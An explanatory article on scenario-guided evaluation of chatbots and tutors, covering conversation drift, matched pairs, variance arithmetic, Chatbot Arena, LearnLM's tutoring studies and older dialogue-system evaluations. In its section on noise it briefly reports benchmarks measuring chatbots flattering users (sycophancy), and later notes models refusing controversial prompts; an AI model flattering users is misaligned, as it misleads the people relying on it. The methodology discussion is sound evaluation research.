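# Scenario-Guided Evaluation of Conversational AI: Comparing Systems over Whole Conversations

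## Comparing conversational systems over many turns

Scenario-guided evaluation compares conversational AI systems, such as chatbots, tutors and voice assistants, over whole conversations. A person or a language model receives a description of a user and the user's goal, then plays that user once with each system. Judges then compare the conversations. Engineers gave callers scenarios to test telephone dialogue systems in the 1990s, and Google has used scenarios since 2024 to compare AI tutors.

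The *system* is the conversational AI under test, including any instructions from its deployer. A *turn* is one message from the user or the system, and a *multi-turn* conversation has several from each. Comparing two systems on a single answer is fairly simple because the evaluator can send both the same question and compare the replies. This method doesn't work over many turns, because the user's second message depends on the system's first reply.

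### Why two conversations drift apart

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, treat a conversation as a chain in which inputs and replies alternate. At step $t$ the system receives the input $q_t$ and gives the reply $r_t$. If $h_t$ stands for everything up to and including $q_t$, the next input follows

$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t).$$

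The user's next message comes from a distribution that depends on the whole history and the reply just given. Two systems that receive the same $q_1$ and reply differently will therefore face different second inputs, and their conversations can diverge further with each turn.

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) reproduces two conversations from trials of two train-timetable systems. Both callers asked to travel from Torino to Milano, and both systems misheard the departure city. The first system asked whether the caller wanted to leave from Trento, and the caller said no. The second assumed the city was Merano and asked for a departure time, so the caller corrected the city and mentioned the evening in the same sentence. Both callers ended up with the same eight o'clock train, but the first system needed 23 utterances and the second needed 10.

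Some of this drift reflects the quality of the system. A clarifying question is good partly because of the answer it draws out, and a tutor who gets a student to attempt the problem has changed the student's next message on purpose. Li and colleagues make this point formally, counting a turn's effect on later turns as part of its quality. Removing the drift therefore removes some of what a multi-turn test is meant to measure, but if all of it is left in, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a system did well because it was better or because its user was easier.

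### Four ways of handling the drift

Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" System A asks what reason the landlord gave. System B lists the usual steps and drafts a letter demanding the money.

Sending both systems identical messages at every turn is the simplest way to keep the comparison even, but the messages may not fit both systems' replies. Suppose the evaluators wrote the tenant's messages beforehand, expecting a reply like A's. The second message reads, "He says I stained the carpet, but it was like that when I moved in." The third reads, "Yes, please write it." Both messages fit the conversation with A, in which A is told the reason, offers to write a letter, and gets a yes. With B, the tenant brings up the carpet unprompted after receiving a finished letter, which is odd but intelligible. The tenant then accepts an offer B never made, to write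 a letter B has already written. Whatever B replies, its score will partly reflect a confused user it would not have met in practice. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) call this conversation drift in *Audio MultiChallenge*, a benchmark for spoken systems. They warn that even a slight divergence in the first reply can invalidate later pre-recorded messages and the marking criteria attached to them.

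A live user can do better than a script because they read both replies before writing the next message. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, works this way. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous systems answer, and the visitor votes for one or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). But each message still goes to both systems. If the tenant answers A's question or asks B to change the letter, the message will not quite fit the other conversation. Google's LearnLM team, which works on AI for education, objected to this design in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). They argued that if both systems must receive the same input on every turn, nobody can see how each would have led a student through a session on its own.

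The objection is mainly about what the site could not measure. The 243,329 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024 averaged 1.3 rounds of prompt and reply, so at least roughly two thirds must have ended after one round. The site, now called Arena, has kept this design for its standard comparisons. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, a visitor enters one prompt and receives two replies, and the same two systems answer any follow-ups until the visitor votes. The site then draws new systems, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that this happens even if the visitor stays in the same chat. A long chat with several votes is therefore a series of short comparisons between different pairs of systems.

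Another solution is to fix the earlier conversation and test only the last reply. Gosai and colleagues do this with 452 recorded conversations. Each system receives the full history, including the assistant's replies, and an automated judge marks its response to the final message. Every system gets the same inputs, and anyone can repeat the test with them. This design is common. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that puts multi-turn benchmarks into one format, gives details of seven. Six of them put reference replies in the history, and only Multi-IF uses the system's own.

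A fixed history is probably the right tool for some questions, such as whether a system remembers a nut allergy when the user later asks for a dessert recipe. In the tenant's case, though, the evaluator would supply a transcript in which someone has already asked for the landlord's reason and the tenant has given it, and would then test the letter. A and B might write equally good letters, but the comparison would leave out the fact that only A would have asked for the reason. For a real tenant, that may be the most important difference between them.

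The conversation history also depends on which system helped produce it. The contributors to *Audio MultiChallenge* talked to either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped once that system failed, so each recording leads up to a weak point of one of those two. One part of the benchmark tests whether a system contradicts its own earlier statements. For any system other than the one recorded, it instead tests consistency with another system's statements, which is a useful but different ability.

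Evaluators can also use *free conversations*, in which people are given no goal, character or topic. Users respond naturally to each system, but one system may get the tenant while the other gets somebody who wants a pasta recipe. A very large number of conversations can compensate for this. In its newer Agent Mode, Arena assigns each session one system at random and scores outcomes such as whether the user confirms that the task is done or whether a correction leads to a satisfactory fix. Random assignment gives every system the same mix of users and tasks on average, so a difference in average outcomes estimates the effect of the system itself. Arena counted 128,244 such sessions in one week. Few evaluators have that much traffic, and with a few hundred conversations, chance differences in who talked to which system could matter a good deal.

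The remaining option is to give people a *scenario*, a structured description of a user, a goal and a context. The person or model that plays the user is the *player*, and a language model acting as the player is a *user simulator*. Here the scenario might describe a tenant who has dated photographs of the carpet, wants the money back without going to court, and has little patience. The player tells A the landlord's reason when A asks for it, and tells B that the letter should mention the photographs. The player sends A and B different messages but plays the same user. In the notation above, the scenario lets $q_{t+1}$ respond to $r_t$ but is meant to hold $P$ constant.

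Using the same scenario doesn't make conversations with different systems fully comparable. A player who has just heard one system's advice may approach the next one differently, and no one plays a part exactly the same way twice. A more serious worry is *ecological realism*, meaning how closely behaviour in the evaluation resembles behaviour in real use. Someone playing a tenant, for example, has no deposit at stake and so may behave differently from a real tenant.

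A scenario's *key properties* are the fields it fixes, including the goal, the opening message, the *persona* (the traits, motives and communication habits that the player adopts) and the *conversation plan* (the background and actions that the player should bring in). The *scenario bank* is the whole set of scenarios in an evaluation. A *matched pair* is two conversations by the same player on the same scenario, one with each system. A *judge* is a person or model that rates a finished conversation without having taken part in it.

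### The claim for scenarios

The LearnLM team made the case for this design in *LearnLM* (December 2024), a report on a version of Google's Gemini trained for tutoring. Experienced tutors played learners in 49 scenarios and produced 2,360 conversations, always pairing LearnLM with one competing system. The report argues that unconstrained conversations between people and AI frequently meander, which makes them "a poor basis for comparison". Scenarios support "relatively repeatable, controlled comparisons" and help evaluators test a diverse range of uses, according to the report.

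This statement makes several claims, and some could be true while others are false. *Repeatability* is how closely a second run of an evaluation reproduces the first run's result. *Coverage* is the share of the uses of interest that the evaluation tests. A bank of ten very similar scenarios might be highly repeatable but cover almost none of those uses. The word "relatively" is needed because a fixed history controls the input more tightly than any scenario can. A bank covers only the uses its writers thought of, whereas free conversations bring in uses that nobody planned. The team's 2025 paper lists the boundaries of its scenario bank among its main limitations.

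The remark about meandering is the weakest part because it includes no figures for how often free conversations wander or how much this makes systems harder to compare. It also relies on the assumption that wandering is a defect of the test, but if real students wander, handling that is part of a tutor's job.

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) recommend scenarios out of a different concern, harms that build up through repeated use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, manipulation and overreliance. Tests of single replies miss these harms because each reply may look harmless while the same pattern, repeated over a conversation, does damage, or because the behaviour may appear only after several turns, as expressions of emotion or selfhood by language models disproportionately do. They therefore argue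 that evaluation should be interactive, following how a system behaves with a user who responds to it. Their first design principle is to build scenarios from users' goals and how they engage with the system, since delegating a task and chatting with no particular aim are different kinds of use.

Ibrahim and colleagues want scenarios because they can be realistic, while the LearnLM team stresses control. These aims can conflict. The more a scenario dictates, the more alike two conversations will be, but the less room the player has to behave like a real user. Ibrahim and colleagues see trade-offs in other methods too. They consider logs of real conversations unmatched in ecological validity, but note that researchers struggle to get access to them and can rarely use them to establish causes. Controlled studies with people can isolate a specific effect, but they are expensive and take place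 in artificial conditions. Simulated users let researchers control how a conversation develops and spare real people from harm, but they make the marginalised groups they are supposed to represent seem more uniform than they are.

Their argument supports multi-turn testing more strongly than it supports role-play. Much of what they want to measure is change in the user's beliefs, decisions, mood or dependence. A player who pretends to be lonely can show how a companion chatbot talks to a lonely person, but the player's own reactions are poor evidence of whether such a person would come to depend on it.

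### Earlier uses of scenarios

Evaluators of spoken dialogue systems ran into the same difficulty in the 1990s. They commonly checked each reply against a key of reference answers, and Walker and colleagues objected that such a key assumes one particular way of conducting the conversation. Danieli and Gerbino (1995), in *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, had given callers to a train-timetable service pictorial scenarios that fixed the two cities and left the departure time open. PARADISE, which Walker and colleagues developed at AT&T, made scenarios part of a general framework. Each scenario has a key of facts that caller and system should have exchanged by the end (Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m.), regardless of how the conversation got there. The success score is $\kappa = (P(A) - P(E))/(1 - P(E))$, where $P(A)$ is the observed agreement with the keys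 and $P(E)$ is the agreement expected by chance. A regression on callers' satisfaction then determines how to weigh success against drawbacks such as length. This works for tasks with a checkable end, such as booking a train, but much tutoring has no such end. A later review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), found that evaluators now use PARADISE much less, mostly as a baseline, and suggested that modern chatbots are too complex for it.

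DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried scenarios on a larger scale in its Communicator programme for booking travel by telephone. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002) report in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* that in 2000 recruited callers rang each of nine systems, with seven fixed tasks and two trips of their own choosing. Each of a caller's nine calls used a different task, according to documentation from the LDC, which distributes the recordings, so the calls were not matched pairs. The organisers had set out the fixed tasks as tables to avoid suggesting wording, but callers read the entries aloud, giving dates as "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". For 2001 the organisers recorded the tasks as speech, paid a bonus for completed itineraries, and gave each caller one system for six months. More than half of that year's 1,242 calls concerned real trips. The PARADISE regression accounted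 for 38% of the variance in satisfaction in 2000 and 27% in 2001, a drop that Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues attribute to more varied tasks and callers.

Medical schools had turned to role-play earlier for a related reason. Each student examined at the bedside met a different patient, so marks depended partly on which patient a student was given. In 1963 the neurologist Howard Barrows, at the University of Southern California, trained a healthy woman to simulate a patient with multiple sclerosis and to report on how each student had examined her. Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson described the technique in *The Programmed Patient* (1964), and medical educators later called such a person a "standardised patient". In scenario-guided evaluation, the player takes the patient's place and the system takes the student's. But a standardised patient learns one case thoroughly and repeats it for many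 candidates, whereas a LearnLM player completed a short training and a quiz, picked a scenario, and enacted it with two systems.

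## When free conversation gives a poor comparison, and when it does not

Two free conversations, one with each system, are a poor basis for choosing between the systems, because one user may rate generously while the other asks about something hard. Averages over several hundred free conversations can be a good basis. The number needed depends on how much ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the system and how much the systems differ in quality. Scenarios reduce only some of that variation.

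### What goes into a rating

Suppose a user talks to system $s$ and then rates the conversation on a seven-point scale. A simple model treats the rating as a sum:

$$Y = \mu_s + t + u + i + e$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the system's average quality, which the evaluator wants to know. The topic contributes $t$, since some topics go well with any system and others go badly. The user contributes $u$, since some people give high marks to everything. The term $i$ is how well this system suits this topic, beyond its average quality. The term $e$ covers everything else, such as a lucky phrasing, randomness in the system's replies or a tired user. Let $T$, $U$, $I$ and $E$ be the variances of these four terms, and assume the terms are independent.

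In free conversation, each system usually gets its own users and topics, so nothing cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rating from the other, and the difference has variance $2(T+U+I+E)$. In a matched pair, $t$ and $u$ are the same in both ratings and cancel, which leaves $2(I+E)$. The interaction $I$ remains because A may be unusually good at tenancy law and B at cooking, and giving both systems the same topic doesn't remove that difference. If one user chats freely with both systems about different topics, only the user's leniency cancels.

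The following figures are illustrative, with $T = 0.64$, $U = 0.49$, $I = 0.16$ and $E = 1.0$. One comparison means two conversations.

| Design | Variance of the difference | Value | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different users and topics | $2(T+U+I+E)$ | 4.58 | 458 |
| One user, different topics | $2(T+I+E)$ | 3.60 | 360 |
| Matched pair | $2(I+E)$ | 2.32 | 232 |

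The last column follows from the standard error of an average, $\sqrt{V/n}$ for $n$ independent differences of variance $V$. It also assumes that each matched pair uses a new scenario, because reusing a few scenarios would repeat the same few values of $i$.

Matching roughly halves the work in this example, but the saving depends on $T$ and $U$. If each were 0.1, the unmatched variance would be 2.72 and matching would save only about 15%.

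The interaction exists but is usually small. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports that the interaction accounted for 4–18% of the variance in scores, with a median of 11%. In the example above, it accounts for 7% of the variance in one system's ratings.

The model above leaves out differences in users' tastes, which probably matter. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 language models. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Such differences in taste end up in $e$, and a matched pair doesn't remove them.

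The variance argument supports matched pairs, and written scenarios are one convenient way to get them. A tenant with a real dispute could also take it to both systems, which would cancel the effects of topic and user just as well. The particular advantage of a scenario is that other people can use it too, including next year, when there is a new system to test and the tenant's dispute has been settled.

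### Short, lazy and wandering conversations

The evaluator can partly control the size of $E$. If a user leaves after two exchanges, the rating depends heavily on whether those two replies happened to be good. If a rating were a plain average over $m$ replies, each with independent noise of variance $v$, that noise would add $v/m$ to $E$, so it would add four times as much in a conversation with three replies as in one with twelve. Real ratings aren't plain averages, since users seem to give the last few replies more weight, but ratings of short conversations should still be noisier.

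They can also hide the difference between systems. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had paid workers choose between two chatbots' replies at every turn. One comparison was between a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters and a version with 90 million. Workers preferred the larger model's first reply only 26% of the time, possibly because it was less likely to say hello. They preferred its second reply 56% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after one reply would have picked the smaller model, though the figures for single turns are rough because there were only a few dozen conversations.

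Lazy users cause a similar problem. A user who types "ok" or "wow" gives neither system much to respond to, so a good system may look much like a bad one. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham et al., 2022) reports that the organisers of ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, discarded the results of their live evaluation because many of the conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions. The median ConvAI2 user wrote 28 words in a conversation, compared with 63 for the workers whom Ji and colleagues accepted in their own study.

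Wandering causes a different problem, because conversations that began on the same topic can end up on different ones. Suppose a tenant opens both conversations with the deposit, then starts asking A about removal firms and telling B about a quarrel with a flatmate. The two ratings concern partly different topics, so the difference between them again includes some of $T$. A conversation plan keeps the player closer to the deposit.

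But the wandering may come from the system. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), a report on an earlier LearnLM model, reviews the known faults of AI tutors that rely on prompting alone. One is that their conversations "tend to meander and have no goal or structure". A player who follows a plan and keeps bringing the session back on course would partly hide this fault. The scenario would then reduce some of the real differences between systems along with the random variation.

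Even a tightly specified scenario leaves a great deal of $E$. Tests with user simulators show this because evaluators can rerun a conversation with the same character, task and instructions. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots flatter their users, ran each scenario three times. Only 49–62% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict every time, compared with the 25% expected if each verdict were a fair coin toss. The conversations themselves were rarely alike. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) ran 148 simulated conversations twice with identical settings, and the two verdicts agreed 79.1% of the time.

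Averages are much steadier than individual results. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) reports that results on chat tasks agreed only moderately between repeats, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.46. Yet the standard deviation of a model's overall pass rate across three repeats was at most 2.0 percentage points. Errors that are independent between conversations mostly cancel over a large number of them. Averaging therefore lets scenario-guided evaluation give steady results despite its noise, and it can do the same for free conversation.

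### What the LearnLM team found in 2024

The LearnLM team compared the two ways of collecting conversations some months before it wrote that unconstrained conversations meander. Jurenka and colleagues set out the trade-offs in a table, summarized below.

| | Unguided | Scenario-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Greater, as participants may really be trying to learn something that interests them | Less, as the structure may go against what motivates the participant |
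| Quality of the data | Higher risk of short or lazy conversations | Some protection against bad data |
| Coverage | May miss situations the evaluators care about | Evaluators can design for a range of situations |

The table doesn't list comparability, although the team explains elsewhere in the report that having one participant play the same scenario with two tutors controls for differences in learners' behaviour and goals. But in 2024 the team's general argument for scenarios was mainly about data quality and coverage, and it conceded the point about validity.

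The same report contains a study of each kind. Both compared LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 trained for tutoring, with ordinary Gemini 1.0 given a published tutoring prompt.

In the unguided study, people recruited online chose an academic video from a list and spent 45 minutes with a tutor, trying to master the material. The conversation was not entirely free, since the evaluators supplied the list and set the aim. Afterwards, 33 learners rated Gemini and 27 rated LearnLM-Tutor by answering seven questions about the session. LearnLM-Tutor scored higher on most questions, but with so few learners, the only statistically significant difference was that those who had used it felt more confident about applying what they had learnt on their own.

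In the scenario-guided study, people with graduate-level knowledge of a subject played learners of that subject. Each worked through the same video and scenario with both tutors. Teaching experts then read the two conversations and compared them on five criteria. Over 189 comparisons, they significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four and had no preference on accuracy.

The study without scenarios had one significant result out of seven, and the study with scenarios had four out of five. The scenarios may not explain this difference, because the studies also differed in size, who talked to the tutors, who did the rating and what the raters had to answer.

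Sample size alone could explain much of the contrast. With the illustrative variances above, independent groups of 33 and 27 give a standard error of 0.39. With 189 independent but unmatched comparisons, the standard error would fall to 0.16, and matching would lower it only a little further, to 0.11.

The result also depended on what the experts were asked. In the scenario-guided study, they rated the same conversations one at a time against a rubric of 27 statements, and LearnLM-Tutor was significantly better on only two of the statements, which were about asking questions and giving the student openings to engage.

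The choice of raters also mattered, at least in the team's later work. In *LearnLM*, the outside experts who read the conversations preferred the new model to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the people who had played the learners had no substantial preference between the two.

The 2024 studies agreed on the main point. When experts rated the unguided conversations one turn at a time, they found LearnLM-Tutor significantly better at promoting engagement. The two statements that reached significance in the scenario-guided study measure much the same thing.

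The report's account of its data gives better support for the team's complaint. The team dropped 60 of its 179 unguided conversations because experts had marked them as poor in quality, and another 17 because they had fewer than ten turns, which left 102. The dropped conversations made up 43% of the total but held only 18% of the messages. The remaining conversations were also unevenly spread over topics. Maths videos accounted for 22 of the 49 conversations with LearnLM-Tutor but only 15 of the 53 with Gemini, so any difference in how maths sessions tend to go would have affected the comparison.

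Discarding bad conversations afterwards is a reasonable remedy, but it can bias the comparison. If a dull tutor makes people give up early, discarding short conversations removes that tutor's worst sessions and raises its average. A scenario that requires a minimum number of messages has a similar problem, because it stops the player from quitting early.

To isolate the effect of scenarios, an evaluator would assign similar people at random to talk freely or play a scenario, and use the same systems, judges and questions for both groups. The 2024 studies were not designed to isolate this effect.

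### Free conversations that gave the same answer twice

Ji and colleagues provide the best evidence that free conversation can support a repeatable comparison. They tested five kinds of model, each with and without a short character description to imitate, making ten chatbots in all. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chose their own topics and sent each chatbot at least ten messages. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as whether it was interesting and whether it stayed on topic.

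The researchers then repeated the whole evaluation with the same settings, and the ten overall scores from the two runs correlated at $r = 0.969$. The topics did vary, since two workers with the same set of chatbots chose the same topic for a given conversation only about 5% of the time.

In a third run, workers had to talk about a given statement from the chatbot's character description. The scores from this run correlated with those from the first free run at $r = 0.984$. Prescribing the topic changed the results no more than repeating the free evaluation did. A prescribed topic is much less than a scenario, since it comes with no goal, persona or plan, but it removes the free choice of topic that supposedly makes conversations hard to compare.

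Agreement on individual pairs was lower. Ji and colleagues tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference, and the two free runs led to the same conclusion for 82% or 84% of pairs, depending on the significance threshold. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, so the conclusion changed for about seven or eight of them. For some of these pairs, the difference may only have passed the threshold in one run and narrowly missed it in the other.

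The screening of workers is one of several features of the study that could explain the high correlations. Each worker talked to five of the chatbots and to a sabotaged one, which gave random replies with some of the words scrambled. Workers did not know which chatbot was sabotaged. The researchers excluded anyone who did not rate it significantly lower than the others, which removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. Agreement between pairs of excluded workers was close to random, while agreement between pairs of workers who passed peaked at a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. Screening probably lowered $E$ a good deal.

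The researchers also standardised the scores, expressing each rating relative to that worker's own average and spread. In principle, this removes $U$ without any matching. It made little difference here because the correlation between the two free runs was already 0.959 with raw scores. Each worker had rated several chatbots, and there were enough workers for lenient and harsh ratings to balance out.

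The number of conversations also helped. After screening, each chatbot had about 108 conversations in the first run and 84 in the second, so differences in topic and user had a fair chance to average out. Worker payments cost no more than $250 per run.

Finally, the chatbots were far apart in quality. If $V$ is the variance of the systems' true quality and each system has $n$ independent conversations, the expected correlation between two runs is roughly

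$$r \approx \frac{V}{V + (T+U+I+E)/n}.$$

With the same illustrative variances and $n = 100$, the correlation is about 0.96 if the systems' true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points, the correlation drops to 0.50, although the conversations are just as noisy.

The chatbots in this study were closer to the first case. In the first run, their average raw scores ranged from 29 to 52, with a clear gap between the six best and the four worst. Any competent evaluation would have separated these two groups, and that alone raises the correlation. Among the six best, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.82 between the two free runs, with the third-place chatbot moving up to second and the sixth-place one to fourth. For the same six, the correlation between the first free run and the run with prescribed topics is about 0.92. Both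 figures are rough because six systems are very few for a correlation, but neither suggests that free choice of topic made the comparison useless.

### When the systems are close together

Averaging over free conversations takes much longer when the systems are all fairly good, as is often the case today. Petrova and colleagues found a clear winner among their 28 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, but many models further down the ranking were statistically indistinguishable despite the huge sample. Participants chose their own topics, but each message went to both models at once, so the topic and the user were the same for both. Petrova and colleagues chose this design because they believed that independent conversations could diverge too much for a fair comparison. They are probably right about a single pair of conversations, but the results of Ji and colleagues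 suggest that averages over a hundred or so can be compared fairly.

When systems are similar in quality, how people judge the conversations may matter as much as how evaluators collect them. Smith and colleagues tested five evaluation methods on three pairs of chatbots. Each pair compared BlenderBot3B with a variant that the researchers expected to be worse. One variant had no minimum reply length, one was much smaller, and one had no special training on dialogue. The table gives the share of comparisons that BlenderBot3B won on the question of which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation. For methods that rate one chatbot at a time, the researchers derived an equivalent share from the separate ratings.

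| Variant | Choosing between replies at each turn | Comparing two whole conversations | Rating one chatbot's replies | Rating one chatbot's whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The fifth method, which compared conversations that each chatbot held with itself, gave 82%, 55% and 66%. No method was the most sensitive for all three pairs. Differences in length stood out when people saw both chatbots side by side. Replies that made little sense in context were obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation, but apparently less obvious to someone reading it afterwards. The smaller model was hard to tell apart from the larger one by any method, and some of the gaps in that row could easily be due to chance.

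In Smith and colleagues' study, every worker played a character described in two sentences and every conversation opened with "Hi!", so the study didn't compare free conversation with scenarios. Still, its results give reason not to expect one way of collecting conversations to be best for every pair of systems. They also make it harder to draw conclusions about scenarios from the LearnLM team's 2024 studies, where the method of judging changed along with everything else.

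The study also gives a practical reason to test systems together. When workers rated one chatbot at a time, the scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available on different days. An evaluator who tests A on Monday and B on Thursday could mistake more generous raters for a better system. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by testing all four chatbots at the same time, which doesn't require a scenario.

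### Qualities that rarely come up

Scenarios have a stronger advantage when free conversations seldom touch on the quality in question. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or most participants may have chosen topics that gave the models no occasion to behave unsafely. Petrova and colleagues can't tell which, but they recommend specialised scenarios for sensitive subjects and high-stakes advice.

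If the second explanation is right, relying on free conversation can require far more comparisons. Suppose only one free conversation in ten gives two systems any chance to differ in safety. The average difference is then a tenth of what it would be if every conversation did. The number of comparisons needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so with the same noise the evaluator would need about a hundred times as many. In the earlier example, matching halved the number of comparisons needed. A scenario that makes the user ask for something risky in every conversation could reduce it far more, provided real users make such requests.

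### What survives of the claim

The LearnLM team calls unconstrained conversations a poor basis for comparison, which is true of single pairs and small samples but too strong as a general rule. With careful participants who chose their own topics and about a hundred conversations per system, two rankings of ten chatbots were nearly the same. Free conversation is a reasonable choice when an evaluator has plenty of users, wants to know which system people prefer overall, and expects a fairly large difference.

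Scenarios are more useful when conversations are expensive, as when every player is an experienced tutor, or when the systems are close. Even then, much of the benefit comes from giving both systems the same user and topic, so the evaluator should check how large $T$ and $U$ are before counting on a big saving. A pilot in which several people each play several scenarios would give a first estimate. For rare but important behaviour, scenarios may be the only practical option.

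The claim that scenarios are relatively repeatable is plausible, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. If an evaluator runs the same ten scenarios twice, any that happen to suit system A will suit it both times, so the two runs may agree almost perfectly and both overrate A. Two runs of free conversation would cover different topics, so if they agree, that is better evidence that the result holds beyond the topics tested.

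## Choosing the uses that the scenarios cover

The choice of uses in a scenario bank can decide which system wins. Leaving that choice to participants in free conversation doesn't solve the problem, because people who can talk about anything tend to talk about a narrow range of things.

### What people say when they can say anything

Developers used the term "open-domain" for chatbots meant to discuss any subject, and evaluators usually tested them by giving people as few instructions as possible. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) argue that this narrows what people talk about, which they call the open-domain paradox. On their view, conversations vary because people's situations vary, and these tests remove the situation. Two people normally begin a conversation with some common ground, meaning knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share,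 including the reason they are talking. For example, a patient who rings a surgery and the receptionist who answers both know that the call is probably about an appointment. Paid participants facing an empty chat window have no such purpose, so they fall back on pleasantries.

The evidence comes from an earlier study, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* They used a list of 39 kinds of conversation, such as gossip, making plans and breaking bad news, which two communication researchers had drawn up from the diaries of 48 students. Two annotators then classified 50 conversations between people and Meena, a Google chatbot, and both labelled 44 of them as mainly small talk. People who chatted with each other under much the same instructions made small talk in 49 of 50 conversations, so the chatbot was probably not the cause.

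Doğruöz and Skantze next tried Blender, a Facebook chatbot, on 16 kinds of conversation. For each kind, one tester talked to Blender and to another person, and five judges compared the two transcripts on a scale from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the person). When the judges rated which partner they would prefer for a long conversation, the median was 2 or 3 for every kind except persuasion, where it was 0. Blender's developers had reported a near tie, with judges preferring Blender to the human chats from the Meena study in 49% of comparisons. When Doğruöz and Skantze's tester suggested deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars, Blender talked about video games and then asked whether the tester had any pets.

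Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that Blender got considerably worse beyond small talk, but their figures don't quite support this. Blender lost at small talk too, where the average preference for the person was 1.8, compared with about 1.9 across the other fifteen kinds of conversation. Blender may have done so much worse than in its developers' evaluation because of something else about the test, such as the tester knowing which partner was the chatbot or having instructions to keep pursuing the subject. The Meena counts are better evidence for the paradox, because they show that free chats left most kinds of conversation untested, whether or not a chatbot would have failed at them.

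### Assistants that people approach with a task

The paradox no longer holds in its original form. Skantze and Doğruöz themselves noted that ChatGPT behaved like an assistant or an interactive search engine and declined to make small talk. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues chose their own topics. Of their conversations, 71.5% were information seeking and 10.5% were requests for personal advice. The conversations covered 41 subject areas, most often health, sport and technology.

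The range of tasks was still narrow. Project planning made up 2.7% of conversations and technical assistance 2.4%. In everyday use, writing accounted for 24% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, and for 40% of those related to work, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The categories differ, so the comparison is rough. But a participant paid to chat for 15 minutes probably has no letter to write or code to fix at that moment, and asks a question instead.

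The tasks also seem to have been easy. A language model reviewed the transcripts and judged that 92.6% of the conversations achieved their purpose. Participants called a tie on task performance and reasoning in 32% of comparisons in the youngest age group and 39% in the oldest. Ties on communication style were less common, at 17–20%. If both models can answer a question, they differ mostly in how they express the answer. To find out which system is more capable, evaluators may need harder tasks than participants choose for themselves.

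Even a sentence of guidance changes what people choose to talk about. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. The unguided conversations tended to be about popular culture, recipes and travel. When asked to talk about their values, people brought up relationships, job searches and religion. When asked for something controversial, they brought up abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

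The ranking of models also changed, which shows that the model people prefer can depend on what they talk about. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Refusals may partly explain this, since Kirk and colleagues found that participants rated them markedly lower, and controversial prompts presumably drew more of them. The rankings used ratings of the opening replies, which the researchers had limited to about 50 words, so they provide little evidence about long conversations.

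Guidance like this takes much less work to write than a scenario, and it is enough if an evaluator only wants more conversation about values. But it doesn't ensure that anyone will ask about a particular problem, such as an eviction notice that expires tomorrow.

### How the LearnLM team built its bank

To build a scenario bank, evaluators collect uses from the people who deploy and use such systems, list the dimensions along which those uses differ, draft scenarios, look for gaps and set weights. *LearnLM* did this in three phases.

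The team began by asking education technology companies, educational institutions and Google's own product teams how they wanted to use AI for teaching. These groups described common uses and problems they had run into, and shared prompts they had written. The team then looked for recurring themes.

The next step was to create a template and a protocol for filling it in. The protocol requires the writer to fill in some fields from fixed lists of eight subjects, two settings (a classroom course or independent study) and four learning goals (learning a new concept, getting help with homework, preparing for a test or practising a skill). The writer composes the rest, such as the learner's character, using guiding questions.

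In the last phase, team members, two of whom had years of experience teaching students and training teachers, drafted scenarios independently. The whole team then reviewed each draft for clarity, completeness, correctness and relevance to the uses from the first phase. It also checked the spread of goals, personas and subjects across the bank and marked gaps for more drafting. This produced 49 scenarios, and the team later repeated the procedure for medical education.

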